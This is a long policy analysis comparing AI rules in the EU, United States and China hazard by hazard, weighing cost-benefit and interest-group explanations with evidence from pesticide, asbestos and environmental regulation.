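Software that sorts job applications may reproduce the discrimination in the records it learned from. The AI Act therefore classes hiring software as high-risk. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), the provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, provide for human oversight and monitor it after sale.

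American law mostly applies after harm has occurred. Federal law has banned discrimination in employment since 1964, whatever tool the employer uses. Illinois passed a law in August 2024 that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use AI. California adopted rules in 2025 that apply its discrimination law to automated hiring decisions and require employers to keep related records for four years. These rules help rejected applicants sue, but they are less strict than the EU's because they do not require anyone to check the software before it is sold.

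China's 2021 personal information law requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. If a decision seriously affects someone, they can ask for an explanation, and they can refuse the decision if a machine made it alone. The law would cover many hiring decisions, but the American state rules target discrimination by hiring tools more directly.

On biometric surveillance, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans police from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places. Police may still use them to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious crimes. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except in emergencies, when they must request it within 24 hours. The Act also bans building face databases by collecting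 pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and most software that infers the emotions of workers or students.

No federal law in the United States does the same, but some states acted years before the EU. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue companies that don't. In 2021 Maine barred most uses of facial recognition by state and local government, with an exception for investigating serious crimes. The EU bans more practices, but Maine's limits on the police came three years earlier and cover recorded images as well as live ones. This is another tie, although the EU's rules cover about 450 million people and Maine's about 1.4 million.

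Chinese rules issued in March 2025 bar companies from making facial recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would work. They restrict the police much less. A 2021 law allows cameras that identify people in public places when public security requires them, as long as there are signs.

### Deepfakes, chatbots and political content

American lawmakers acted early against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. Virginia made it a crime to share them in 2019. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made publishing them a crime nationwide and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

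The EU told its member countries in 2024 to make sharing such images a crime, and in July 2026 it added a rule against the tools that make them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids companies to sell AI systems intended to make such images. It also covers general image generators that predictably produce them, unless the company has taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU now has the stronger rule against the tools, and the United States has the more exact deadline for removing the images, so the two score equally. China is stricter than both, because its 2023 measures forbid generative AI services to produce any obscene material, whether or not it shows a real person.

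California has the most detailed of these rules on children's use of chatbots. Its law of October 2025 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The company must also take measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors, and must have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts.

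The AI Act has only general rules on this hazard. It bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, and it requires chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to them. In December 2025, its regulators published draft rules on human-like chatbots, with strict requirements on emotional manipulation and the protection of minors. China's binding duty is older and broader than California's but less precise.

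China also led on labels for synthetic media. Its "deep synthesis" rules, adopted in November 2022, require labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people. Its 2025 labelling measures require both a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file, and they require platforms to check for the hidden label. Article 50 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024 and applied from August 2026, requires AI companies to mark synthetic content in a way that machines can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is one. California's 2024 labelling law is narrower, since it covers only generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. The second part of the University of Turku's comparison treats labelling as a notable case of convergence among the three jurisdictions. They do share the general idea, but the Chinese rules require more.

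Political content is harder to score because the governments are worried about different things. China's 2023 measures forbid AI services to generate content that incites people to overthrow the state, and require them to uphold "core socialist values". Since March 2022, the government has also required services to register algorithms that can influence public opinion. The Chinese rules are partly meant to protect the government from its critics. The AI Act tries to protect voters from manipulation by classing systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk.

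American law is the least strict of the three, largely because the Constitution protects political speech. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video shortly before an election with the aim of influencing the result. But in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against election deepfakes because it violated free speech. China has by far the strictest rules on political content, at least on paper, though many people would consider the rules themselves the danger.

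### Driverless cars

The AI Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's vehicle laws. Since August 2022, these laws have required manufacturers to get official approval for an automated driving system before selling it. China's 2021 national rules require permission to test automated vehicles on public roads. American federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but since 2021 they have had to report crashes that involve automated driving.

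A 2012 California law requires companies to get the state's permission before they put driverless cars on its roads, rather than leaving approval to the manufacturer. The EU, the United States and China therefore all require official permission somewhere. All three pairs count as ties, because ranking them further would require comparing technical tests and the conditions of individual permits.

### The scores

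Each entry gives the stricter side as of December 2026 and the main reason.

| Hazard | EU and United States | EU and China | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | EU: providers must reduce risks, with larger fines | EU: duties specific to the most capable models | US: state laws name weapons and cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Tie: EU duty is stronger, states cover internal use more clearly | EU: duty to reduce large-scale risks | US: states require incident reports |
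| Discrimination in hiring | EU: checks before sale | EU: checks before sale | US: state rules on hiring tools |
| Biometric surveillance | Tie: EU bans more practices, Maine limited police earlier | EU: limits on police | US: Maine's limits on police |
| Sexual deepfakes | Tie: EU bans tools, US sets removal deadline | China: bans all obscene output | China: bans all obscene output |
| Chatbots for children | US: California's detailed duties | China: duty to prevent over-reliance | Tie: China's duty is wider, California's more precise |
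| Unlabelled synthetic media | EU: covers services of any size | China: two labels, and platforms must check | China: two labels, and platforms must check |
| Political content | EU: controls on systems that influence voters | China: content limits and registration | China: content limits and registration |
| Driverless cars | Tie: EU and California require approval | Tie: both require permission | Tie: China and California require permission |

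The EU is stricter than the United States on four hazards and less strict on one, with four ties. On the scale used for the 100 hazards, the average is

$$\frac{4 - 1}{9} \approx 0.33$$

The average for the 100 hazards was close to zero, but nine hand-picked hazards cannot show that Europe is more precautionary about AI than about other things.

The choice of hazards affects China's result even more. China and the EU each lead on four hazards, but all four of China's concern what AI systems may generate or say to people. A list with fewer such hazards would make the EU look stricter than China. The Chinese scores are also the least certain, because many of China's duties are broad and how strict they are in practice depends on how officials interpret them.

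### If only federal rules count

Most of the American entries in the table rest on state law, so the results are very different if the states are left out. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the federal government has no comprehensive AI statute. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws between January and mid-October 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

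| Comparison | Counting states | Federal rules only |
|---|---|---|
| EU and United States | EU 4, US 1, tied 4 | EU 8, US 0, tied 1 |
| United States and China | US 4, China 3, tied 2 | US 0, China 8, tied 1 |

The average for the EU and the United States rises from 0.33 to 0.89. Sexual deepfakes remain a tie because the Take It Down Act is federal. The EU takes the lead from the United States on chatbots for children. The written federal rule on catastrophic misuse is the voluntary testing order of June 2026. Neither count includes the federal government's controls on the release of particular models that year. The remaining tie with China is on hiring, where federal discrimination law and China's rules on automated decisions protect applicants in different ways.

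Whether a state law should count as an American rule depends on the hazard. SB 53 binds any large developer that offers its models in California, which in practice means all the leading American ones, so it makes sense to count it. Maine's limits on facial recognition, however, don't protect someone in Texas. If they were excluded, the EU would lead on biometric surveillance and be ahead overall by five hazards to one.

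The federal count may also become more relevant. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, and the White House has since asked Congress to override many of them.

### Dates and weights

The method dates each rule by its enactment, so it does not account for postponements. The EU's duties for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The content of the duties did not change, so the EU keeps its lead on hiring, although providers do not yet have to carry out the checks.

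The delay may also have a permanent effect. The high-risk duties generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. A company that starts selling hiring software in early 2027 would have been covered under the old date. Under the new one, it may never have to comply as long as it leaves the design largely alone. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

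If we count only the duties that already apply, the United States leads on hiring, because the rules in Illinois and California are in force. Political content becomes a tie, because the EU's duties for systems that influence voters have the same new date and so do not count, although its duty to disclose deepfakes already applies. The EU therefore loses its advantage, with two leads each and five ties.

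Equal weights cause the same trouble here as they did with the 100 hazards, since a tie on loss of control affects the average no more than a tie on labelling would. Suppose catastrophic misuse and loss of control are each ten times as important as any other hazard on the list. The average for the EU and the United States, counting states, becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 10 \times 0 + 3 - 1}{10 + 10 + 7} = \frac{12}{27} \approx 0.44$$

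A reader who thinks the EU's duty to reduce risk matters more than the states' clearer coverage of internal models would score loss of control as a European lead. That would raise the weighted average to 22/27, or 0.81. With equal weights, it would raise the average only from 0.33 to 0.44. If catastrophic risks get the most weight, most of the result depends on this one difficult judgment.

A tie also doesn't show how strict the two sides are. The EU and the American states tie on loss of control because both have rules, but two governments that had ignored the hazard would also tie. Readers who want to know how well the world controls a hazard, rather than who is ahead, need to look at the rules themselves.

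### Whether anyone is stricter across the board

The United Kingdom has no general AI law and, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe, relies on the existing regulator for each sector. But it has made creating sexual deepfakes a crime, and in 2024 it passed a detailed law on automated vehicles.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is milder than the EU's law. It relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies.

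South Korea adopted a broad AI law in January 2025, which took effect a year later. It requires labels on generative AI and sets extra duties for high-impact systems and very large models. But it also promotes the AI industry, and its largest fines are only about $20,000.

No jurisdiction is the strictest on every hazard. The EU comes closest, and it is at least as strict as the United States on all nine hazards if only federal rules count. But California has gone further than the EU on chatbots for children, and China is stricter than the EU on all four hazards that involve content or conversation. China's written rules are weaker than the EU's on catastrophic misuse, loss of control, hiring and police surveillance.

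A country's general attitude to AI risk therefore cannot explain these rules, just as a general attitude to risk could not explain the rules on beef and blood. The Chinese government, for example, tightly controls what a chatbot may say but leaves the police fairly free to use facial recognition. Any good explanation has to account for such differences within a single country.

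## The view that governments fit rules to their own risks and costs

A government that is strict about one AI hazard and lax about another may have judged that the first does more harm or is cheaper to control. The same reasoning could explain differences between countries. If each government weighs the harm a rule would prevent against what the rule would cost, governments that face different risks and costs will adopt different rules.

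Two countries could have very different rules without either making a mistake. One may have more people exposed to a hazard, or people who are more vulnerable to it. It may find the hazard more expensive to avoid, or care more about avoiding it. Its courts may also make companies pay for the injuries they cause, which gives companies a reason to be careful and reduces the need for rules set in advance.

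Both Europe and the United States have endorsed this kind of weighing. A 1993 US executive order directed agencies to base regulations on sound science and maximise net benefits. The European Commission's 2000 policy on precaution calls for proportionate measures that take account of the costs and risks of the alternatives, including doing nothing. Wiener and Rogers thought the two documents were similar enough that one might expect European and American rules to converge.

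### A rule for deciding

Suppose two countries of the same size are considering whether to ban a pesticide that may cause cancer. Officials in both put the chance that it does at 10 per cent. If it does, a ban would prevent 200 cases a year, and both governments value preventing a case at $10 million. A government that weighs harm against cost should ban the pesticide if

$$p \times n \times v > C$$

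where *p* is the chance that the pesticide is dangerous, *n* is the number of cases a ban would then prevent each year, *v* is the value of preventing one case and *C* is the yearly cost of the ban. The left side is the expected harm avoided. In both countries it is 0.10 × 200 × $10 million, or $200 million a year.

In the first country, farmers can switch to another pesticide at a cost of $50 million a year. In the second, no substitute works on the main crop and a ban would cost $400 million. The first country should ban the pesticide and the second should not, even though their scientists fully agree.

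We can also calculate how likely the danger must be for a ban to be worthwhile. If the pesticide is dangerous, a ban prevents $2 billion of harm a year, so the break-even chance is 50/2,000, or 2.5 per cent, in the first country and 400/2,000, or 20 per cent, in the second. The two governments will disagree as long as the estimated chance of danger is between these figures. If new studies raised it to 30 per cent, both should ban the pesticide.

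Differences in values or exposure can matter just as much. If the second country valued preventing a case at $25 million, a ban would avoid $500 million in expected harm, and that country should ban the pesticide too. If people in the first country ate so little of the crop that a ban would prevent only 40 cases, it would avoid $40 million in expected harm, and that country should allow the pesticide.

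### False alarms and missed dangers

The first country's ban has a 90 per cent chance of being a false alarm, in which case its farmers will pay $50 million a year to avoid a harmless chemical. The ban is still the right decision, because missing a real danger would be much worse. The table compares the expected annual losses from the two errors for each country.

| | False alarm, if it bans | Missed danger, if it does not ban |
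|---|---|---|
| First country | 0.9 × $50 million = $45 million | 0.1 × ($2,000 million − $50 million) = $195 million |
| Second country | 0.9 × $400 million = $360 million | 0.1 × ($2,000 million − $400 million) = $160 million |

A government that follows the rule will therefore often look foolish afterwards. The first country will probably have banned something safe, and the second may have allowed something that gave people cancer. The outcome of a single case is weak evidence of how well a government weighed the risks.

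In 1978 Page argued that regulators should lean towards acting early, because a missed danger harms people's health while a false alarm costs only money. Wiener and Rogers reply that precautions can harm health too. Blood banks that turn away regular donors over mad cow disease, for example, have to rely more on new donors, who may carry infections that the tests miss. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense as a kind of insurance. But Sunstein argues that because there are risks on all sides, a government that tried to take precautions against all of them could not do anything.

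The case for acting early is stronger when the harm is irreversible. Suppose that a study will show within a year whether the pesticide is dangerous. If the second country waits for the result, the expected cost of the harm is $200 million. A one-year ban would cost $400 million, so the country should wait. Now suppose that one year of spraying would contaminate the groundwater and, if the pesticide is dangerous, cause 200 cases a year for ten years. The expected cost of waiting rises to 0.1 × 10 × $2 billion, or $2 billion. The country should ban the pesticide now and lift the ban if the study finds that it is safe.

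However, rules can also have irreversible effects. If growers responded to the ban by cutting down their orchards, they might go on losing $400 million a year for five years after the government lifted it. This extra $2 billion has a 90 per cent chance of being wasted, which raises the expected cost of acting early by $1.8 billion, to $2.2 billion. In that case, the country should wait after all. So irreversibility favours early action mainly when the government can undo the rule more easily than the harm.

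### What the pesticide decisions show

It is much harder to find out whether governments actually decide this way. The best statistical test is probably Cropper and colleagues' study of how the EPA decided, crop by crop, whether to ban 19 cancer-causing pesticides. American law required the agency to weigh risks against benefits and to publish its estimates of both, so the researchers could compare its decisions with the figures its officials had seen. The agency would propose a decision, invite public comments and then decide.

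Three of the researchers summarised the results for Resources magazine in 1991:

| Factor | Change in the chance of a ban, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Comment from an environmental group | +49 |
| Comment from a growers' organisation | −27 |
| Comment from academics, who mostly supported growers or manufacturers | −19 |
| Evidence that the pesticide harms reproduction | +15 |
| Each additional $1 million of farmers' losses in the first year | −1 |

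A higher risk of cancer for applicators, the workers who spray the pesticide, also made a ban more likely. By comparing this effect with the effect of farmers' losses, Cropper and colleagues could work out how much the agency was willing to make farmers lose to prevent one case. In their model, a higher score means a higher chance of a ban. Each additional case per million applicators, over a working lifetime, raised the score by 0.00067. Each million dollars of farmers' losses lowered it by 0.066. The researchers assumed that there were 10,000 applicators who each worked for 35 years. One case a year among them would be 35 cases over their working lives, or 3,500 per million. The implied value of preventing a case is therefore

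$$\frac{3{,}500 \times 0.00067}{0.066} \approx 35.5$$

million dollars, in 1986 prices. This figure is uncertain. Its standard error is $19.5 million, and the EPA had no estimate of applicators' cancer risk for nearly half of the 245 uses.

The implied value of preventing a case among people who ate the food was $60,000, nearly 600 times less. This may be partly because applicators faced much larger individual risks and were easier to identify. Officials may also have distrusted the estimates for consumers. For instance, the agency calculated that one fungicide on macadamia nuts caused 200 cancer cases a year. It assumed that the nuts carried as much of the chemical as the law allowed, although most of it disappears before anyone eats them.

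The data did not support some specialists' suggestion that the EPA bans any pesticide above a certain level of risk, allows any below another level, and considers costs only in between. The agency banned the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables, including some where the risks were tiny, apparently because farmers would lose almost nothing.

Lobbying also had a large effect. A growers' comment reduced the chance of a ban by about as much as an additional $27 million in losses, and the average loss was only $9.1 million. This could still reflect an honest weighing of risks and costs. The EPA's figures covered only the first year of losses, and growers were more likely to comment when their losses were high, so officials may have learned from the comments about costs that the figures left out. But the effect of lobbying could also be larger than estimated. The researchers could not measure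 the influence of pesticide manufacturers, because manufacturers commented on almost every decision.

The value of preventing an applicator's cancer stayed about the same, at $32 million to $39 million, whether or not the model included comments. Lobbying therefore seems to have supplemented the weighing of risks and costs rather than replaced it.

However, public comment did seem to change how the agency weighed risks and costs. In a companion paper, *Pesticide Regulation and the Rule-making Process* (1992), Cropper, Evans, Berardi and Ducla-Soares studied the 116 bans that the EPA proposed, 45 of which it later dropped. New estimates of risks and costs could not explain most of these reversals, and the researchers found no sign that officials had altered the estimates to justify them. But the implied value of preventing one case of cancer among people who apply pesticides fell from $72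 million in the proposals to $35 million in the final decisions. If that value reflected only what the public thought a life was worth, it should not have halved after farmers commented. The researchers suspect that staff were inclined to ban a pesticide once it was under review, in which case the comments may have corrected a bias.

### Later tests

Newcomb (2012), in *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, studied a much larger set of decisions, covering whether the EPA renewed its approval of older pesticides for 2,722 uses on food crops. Risk had a weaker effect here. The agency was more likely to cancel pesticides that were dangerous to handle. There is weak evidence that it was also more likely to cancel those whose risk to infants and children exceeded its own threshold of concern. Dietary risk to the whole population had no statistically significant effect.

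Spending had a clearer effect. An additional $500,000 spent on a pesticide was associated with a 2 per cent increase in the chance of renewal. This fits both explanations, because farmers' spending reflects how useful a pesticide is to them but is also the manufacturer's revenue. Monsanto and Dow were the most successful companies even after Newcomb took risk and spending into account. They may have had more influence, or they may have submitted better evidence. Media coverage of a pesticide made no apparent difference.

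*When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) extended the test to 39 asbestos products and 40 sources of toxic air pollution. Risks and costs alone explained at least 85 per cent of the decisions. By comparison, guessing "no ban" for every pesticide decision would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Among asbestos products, the EPA banned a type of brake lining at a cost of about $100,000 per cancer case prevented, but allowed a missile liner for which a ban would have cost more than $3 billion per case.

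For air pollution, the law required the EPA to protect health without considering costs. The agency considered them anyway until 1987, when a court ordered it to stop wherever the risk to the most exposed person was unacceptably high. The implied value of preventing a cancer case then rose from $16 million to $194 million. For asbestos, the implied value was about $49 million. Workers in risky jobs, by comparison, were paid about $5 million extra per expected death. The EPA can hardly have been applying the public's view of what a life is worth if its figure varied this much with the law and the pollutant.

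Other American regulators may have weighed risks less carefully. *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999) examined the cleanup of 130 hazardous waste sites and found that political factors and biased perceptions of risk largely determined officials' cleanup targets. The officials did not distinguish between risks to people who lived near a site and to those who might be exposed in future.

Each of these studies covers one country, but the view is supposed to explain differences between countries. The closest international test concerns legal limits on pesticide residues in food. *The political economy of maximum residue limits* (Karemera, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) takes each chemical's toxicity into account and finds that countries which spend more on public health set stricter limits, while those with a comparative advantage in growing fruit and vegetables set looser ones. This is roughly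 what we would expect if governments weighed harm against cost, although powerful fruit growers would have the same effect. But *The political economy of food standard determination* (Li, Xiong and Beghin, 2014) finds that countries set stricter limits in their more competitive sectors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger industry makes strict rules more costly.

### The missing calculations

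Wiener and Rogers noticed a lack of careful analysis in the blood case, and this is a wider problem for this view. They object that neither Europe nor the United States explained the risks, side effects, values and costs of its decisions in enough detail to persuade an outsider.

A defender could reply that governments can weigh risks and costs without publishing a calculation. Cropper and colleagues inferred from the EPA's decisions how it traded off cancer against money, although the agency had never announced a trade-off. Officials may have reasons to keep quiet, since few politicians want to say how much they would be willing to spend to prevent a case of cancer.

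This reply is plausible, but it makes the view very hard to test. If nobody has to write the numbers down, we can always find a cost or a value that makes a decision look sensible. China's strict control of political content would count as honest weighing if we assumed that its government valued avoiding criticism highly enough. The view only has real content if the harms and costs are the public's, and if someone estimated them before the decision or independently of it.

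Governments have published some of this analysis for AI. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) accompanied the original proposal for the AI Act, though lawmakers later added the duties for the most capable models. The UK government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* compared four options, from doing nothing to creating a central AI regulator.

The benefits of AI rules are harder to quantify than the costs. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a study for the British government, points out that most analyses of such rules concentrate on compliance costs and that the study behind the EU's assessment calculated only those. Frontier Economics also modelled customers' trust and investment, but it discussed harm to consumers only in words. The UK government's more recent *Copyright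 and artificial intelligence impact assessment* gave no monetary estimates and chose no preferred option, because the evidence was changing so quickly. When only the costs are quantified, nobody can check whether the expected harm avoided exceeds them.

### Predictions for AI rules

If governments fit AI rules to their own risks and costs, cheap rules should spread widely, and the spread of expensive ones should depend on who has to pay. Making platforms remove sexual deepfakes costs little, and the EU, the United States and China all have rules against such images. Binding safety duties for frontier AI should be rarer in places with many developers. California regulated frontier developers early even though several of the leading companies are based there, but its law mostly requires what those companies were already doing, so the cost was low.

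The view also predicts the order in which governments act. As evidence of a danger grows, those with the lowest costs of regulating relative to the harm they face should regulate first, and the others should follow once the estimated harm exceeds their own costs. A shock common to all countries should therefore push their rules in the same direction, though by different amounts and at different times. Rules should loosen if the danger turns out to be smaller, or the cost higher, than officials thought.

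Differences in cost between countries should matter much less if the possible catastrophe is large enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models what happens if governments slow AI development to leave more time for safety research. In one of its calculations, slowing down reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent and costs 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. The paper does not compare this benefit with the cost, but its figures imply that slowing down is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be at least 13/67, or about a fifth, as bad as losing all of those services. Any government that accepted these numbers should slow down, even if its costs were several times higher than its neighbour's.

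Governments that agreed on a risk this large should therefore have similar rules. If their rules differ, the view implies that the governments with laxer rules estimate the risk to be much lower or doubt that stricter rules would reduce it. There would be strong evidence against the view if a government accepted a high estimate of the risk, believed that an affordable rule would reduce it, and still declined to adopt that rule.

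## The view that rules follow industry interests and national rivalry

If a government accepts that a danger is large but rejects an affordable rule against it, companies that would lose money may have persuaded it, or it may fear falling behind a rival state. But company lobbying and national rivalry can also lead governments to adopt rules that are stricter than the danger justifies.

### Why small groups often win

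The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of this view in 1971. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Suppose a rule would cost five AI developers $20 million each a year and save 100 million people $2 each. The public would gain $200 million, twice what the developers would lose. But each developer would have good reason to spend a few million dollars fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon writing to a legislator over $2. People would also get their $2 whether or not they campaigned for the rule, so most would leave the work to others, and officials would hear mainly from the developers.

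Lobbying favours whichever side has a few members with a lot at stake, and sometimes that side wants a strict rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many well-organised groups, including lawyers, schools and universities, health care providers and media companies. A lawyers' association may have as much reason to lobby for a ban on automated legal advice as an AI company has to lobby against one.

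Sam Peltzman explained in 1976 why an organised group seldom gets everything it wants. A politician who favours an industry gains its support but loses some votes elsewhere, and will stop when another favour would lose more support than it gains. Peltzman also expected rules to favour producers more in recessions and consumers more in booms.

### Rules that hurt competitors

A company may welcome a costly rule if its competitors would suffer more. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year, regardless of size. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 40 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. If the rule drove five of these small developers out of business and the large one won all their customers, the large one would gain $250 million in revenue. Wiener and Rogers call lobbying for such rules "predation by regulation". It pushes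 towards strict rules, especially ones with high fixed costs.

Such a company may have sincere allies. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists in the American South who campaigned on moral grounds for bans on Sunday alcohol sales and the illegal sellers who profited from those bans. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, warns that campaigns for AI safety could help large AI companies in a similar way.

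It is unclear how often this happens. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that technology companies that call for regulation often shape it to protect themselves from competition. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that the industry has very rarely lobbied for this kind of protection in recent decades. The American state laws on frontier AI fit the second account better, because their revenue threshold would exempt the small competitors in the example from the main duties. A large company that wanted to use the law against small ones would have opposed that exemption.

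### Protecting producers at home

Governments may also use safety rules to shield domestic producers. This should lead to strict rules for products that are mostly imported and lenient ones for products made at home. Wiener and Rogers suggest that this may explain both beef disputes, in which each side was stricter about the other's beef than about its own.

The EU's ban on the milk hormone shows how hard it can be to separate economic protection from caution. Officials worried about small farms, and they knew that Europe already produced too much milk and that more productive cows might require more subsidies. In 1990 the EU banned the hormone until the end of 1999, partly to allow time for research. Researchers found that the hormone increased udder infections and that treated cows had more foot and leg disorders, so the EU made the ban permanent to protect the animals. The ban may have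 started mainly as economic protection, but it later had a good justification.

A government that honestly weighs risks and benefits can also end up favouring a large domestic industry. The clearest sign of protectionism is therefore a rule that treats foreign and domestic companies differently when their products are equally dangerous.

### Fear of losing a lead

Suppose a strict AI rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year in each of two rival states and would cost each state's developers $6 billion. If only one state adopts the rule, it also loses $7 billion worth of commercial and military advantages to the other. The table shows what each state gains or loses, in billions of dollars a year.

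| | State B is strict | State B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | A +4, B +4 | A −3, B +7 |
| **State A is lenient** | A +7, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

Each state does better by being lenient, whatever the other does, so both are lenient and gain nothing. They would both gain $4 billion if both were strict.

But rivalry does not rule out strict rules. It raises the threshold above which a state should adopt the rule from $6 billion of prevented harm, the cost of the rule, to $13 billion, the cost plus the value of the lead. If new evidence showed that the rule would prevent $14 billion of harm, each state should adopt it even if the other did not.

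Rivalry can also make rules stricter if stricter rules would hurt the rival more. Wiener and Rogers suggest that Europe may have wanted deep cuts in greenhouse gases partly because the cuts would cost the United States and Japan more. But they hesitate to explain differences in precaution by economic competition. They found few signs that Europe and the United States were responding to each other's moves, and much of the regulation on both sides seemed to address domestic concerns.

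### Pushers, draggers, intermediates and bystanders

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, tried to predict which countries would support strict international rules on pollution. They considered only how much the pollution harms a country, which they call its ecological vulnerability, and how much it would cost the country to reduce it.

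| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers should demand strict rules, because they would gain much and pay little. Draggers should resist them. Bystanders and intermediates should fall in between, bystanders because they have little reason to care either way, and intermediates because they want protection but would find it expensive.

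An honest government would weigh most of these factors, so successful predictions would not show that industries control policy. But Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also found that countries favoured stricter rules when they hoped to sell technology for reducing pollution.

*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) tests the classification on the talks that led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required European countries to cut sulphur pollution, a cause of acid rain, by at least 30 per cent. It reports that the predictions were largely right for ozone. For sulphur, only the pushers behaved as expected, while most countries in the other groups were passive.

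Based on the numbers, West Germany should have been a dragger on ozone and the United States an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the talks, possibly because costs were falling. American producers believed they had a lead in CFC substitutes. By 1990, the West German government had concluded that substitutes were nearly ready for almost every use and had announced that it would phase out CFCs by 1995. This announcement came after the 1987 agreement, so it is weaker evidence of why West Germany changed its position during the talks.

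West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. This fits the theory if countries respond to the harm they believe they face. Politics played a larger part in Britain. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note in their 1994 article that the environment department was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Britain also objected to measuring cuts from 1980, because it could easily have met the target with a baseline in the early 1970s. The cost of a rule therefore depends partly on details that governments can negotiate, such as the baseline year.

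The theory has been less accurate on climate change. In 1995 Ian Rowlands used it to predict whether each of 24 countries would push for an agreement, resist one or stay passive. Eleven of the predictions were correct. Guessing at random among the three positions would get eight right on average, and would get at least 11 right about 14 per cent of the time.

*Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (Schuster, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, found that the theory predicted countries' exact positions about a third of the time and their approximate positions about two-thirds of the time. This is not much better than chance. If four positions are ordered from pusher to dragger, random guesses would be exactly right 25 per cent of the time and within one step 62.5 per cent of the time.

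Interest groups may explain some of what the theory misses. *Environmental Policy, Public Interest and Political Market*, a study of 22 OECD countries, found that pressure groups explained the strictness of environmental policy better than the public interest did. But in interviews that Yasuko Kawashima published in 1997, experts in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan said that individual political leaders had been among the most decisive influences on their countries' climate policies.

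The classification may be hard to apply to AI. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that it becomes less reliable when countries differ little. Many countries run much of the same software, so they may be about equally vulnerable to AI-assisted cyberattacks. In that case, cost would have to explain most of the differences in their rules. The EU would be a pusher and the United States an intermediate, which fits the EU's binding duties and the US federal order on voluntary testing. California's early law on frontier AI fits less well, although it cost developers little.

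### AI regulation as a game

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes regulation as a game in which governments and technology companies take turns. In the simplest version, a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply, leave the country, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to customers at home. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to cover the activity abroad.

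Google Books shows how a company can evade one jurisdiction's rules by doing the work in another. Google scanned books in the United States, where the courts ruled that the copying was fair use. Europeans could see extracts online, but Google avoided liability for the scanning under European copyright law because it had not taken place in Europe.

The government's likely response affects what companies do. Suppose an AI company earns $200 million a year in a country, and a new rule on training models would cost it $80 million. Training abroad would avoid the rule and cost an extra $30 million, leaving the company with $170 million instead of $120 million, so it moves its training. The government then applies the rule to every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained. If the company keeps training abroad without complying and has a 50 per cent chance of a $150 million fine, it would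 be left with $95 million on average. It should therefore comply and keep $120 million. But if compliance cost $250 million and the fine were $400 million, the company would lose money on average either way and should leave the market.

A country can therefore end up with no rule, with general compliance, with some companies complying and others evading, or without the companies' products.

When several countries set rules, companies can reward a country for having lax ones. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. As the companies brought more well-paid jobs and exports, Ireland had more reason to please them, although other EU countries bore some of the costs. Governments also care whether they are ahead of their rivals.

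Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes for the world as a whole:

| Outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local rules | Governments tolerate some evasion, and companies can adapt their products cheaply | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Conflicting rules are expensive, and governments can bridge their differences | Competition law, especially on mergers |
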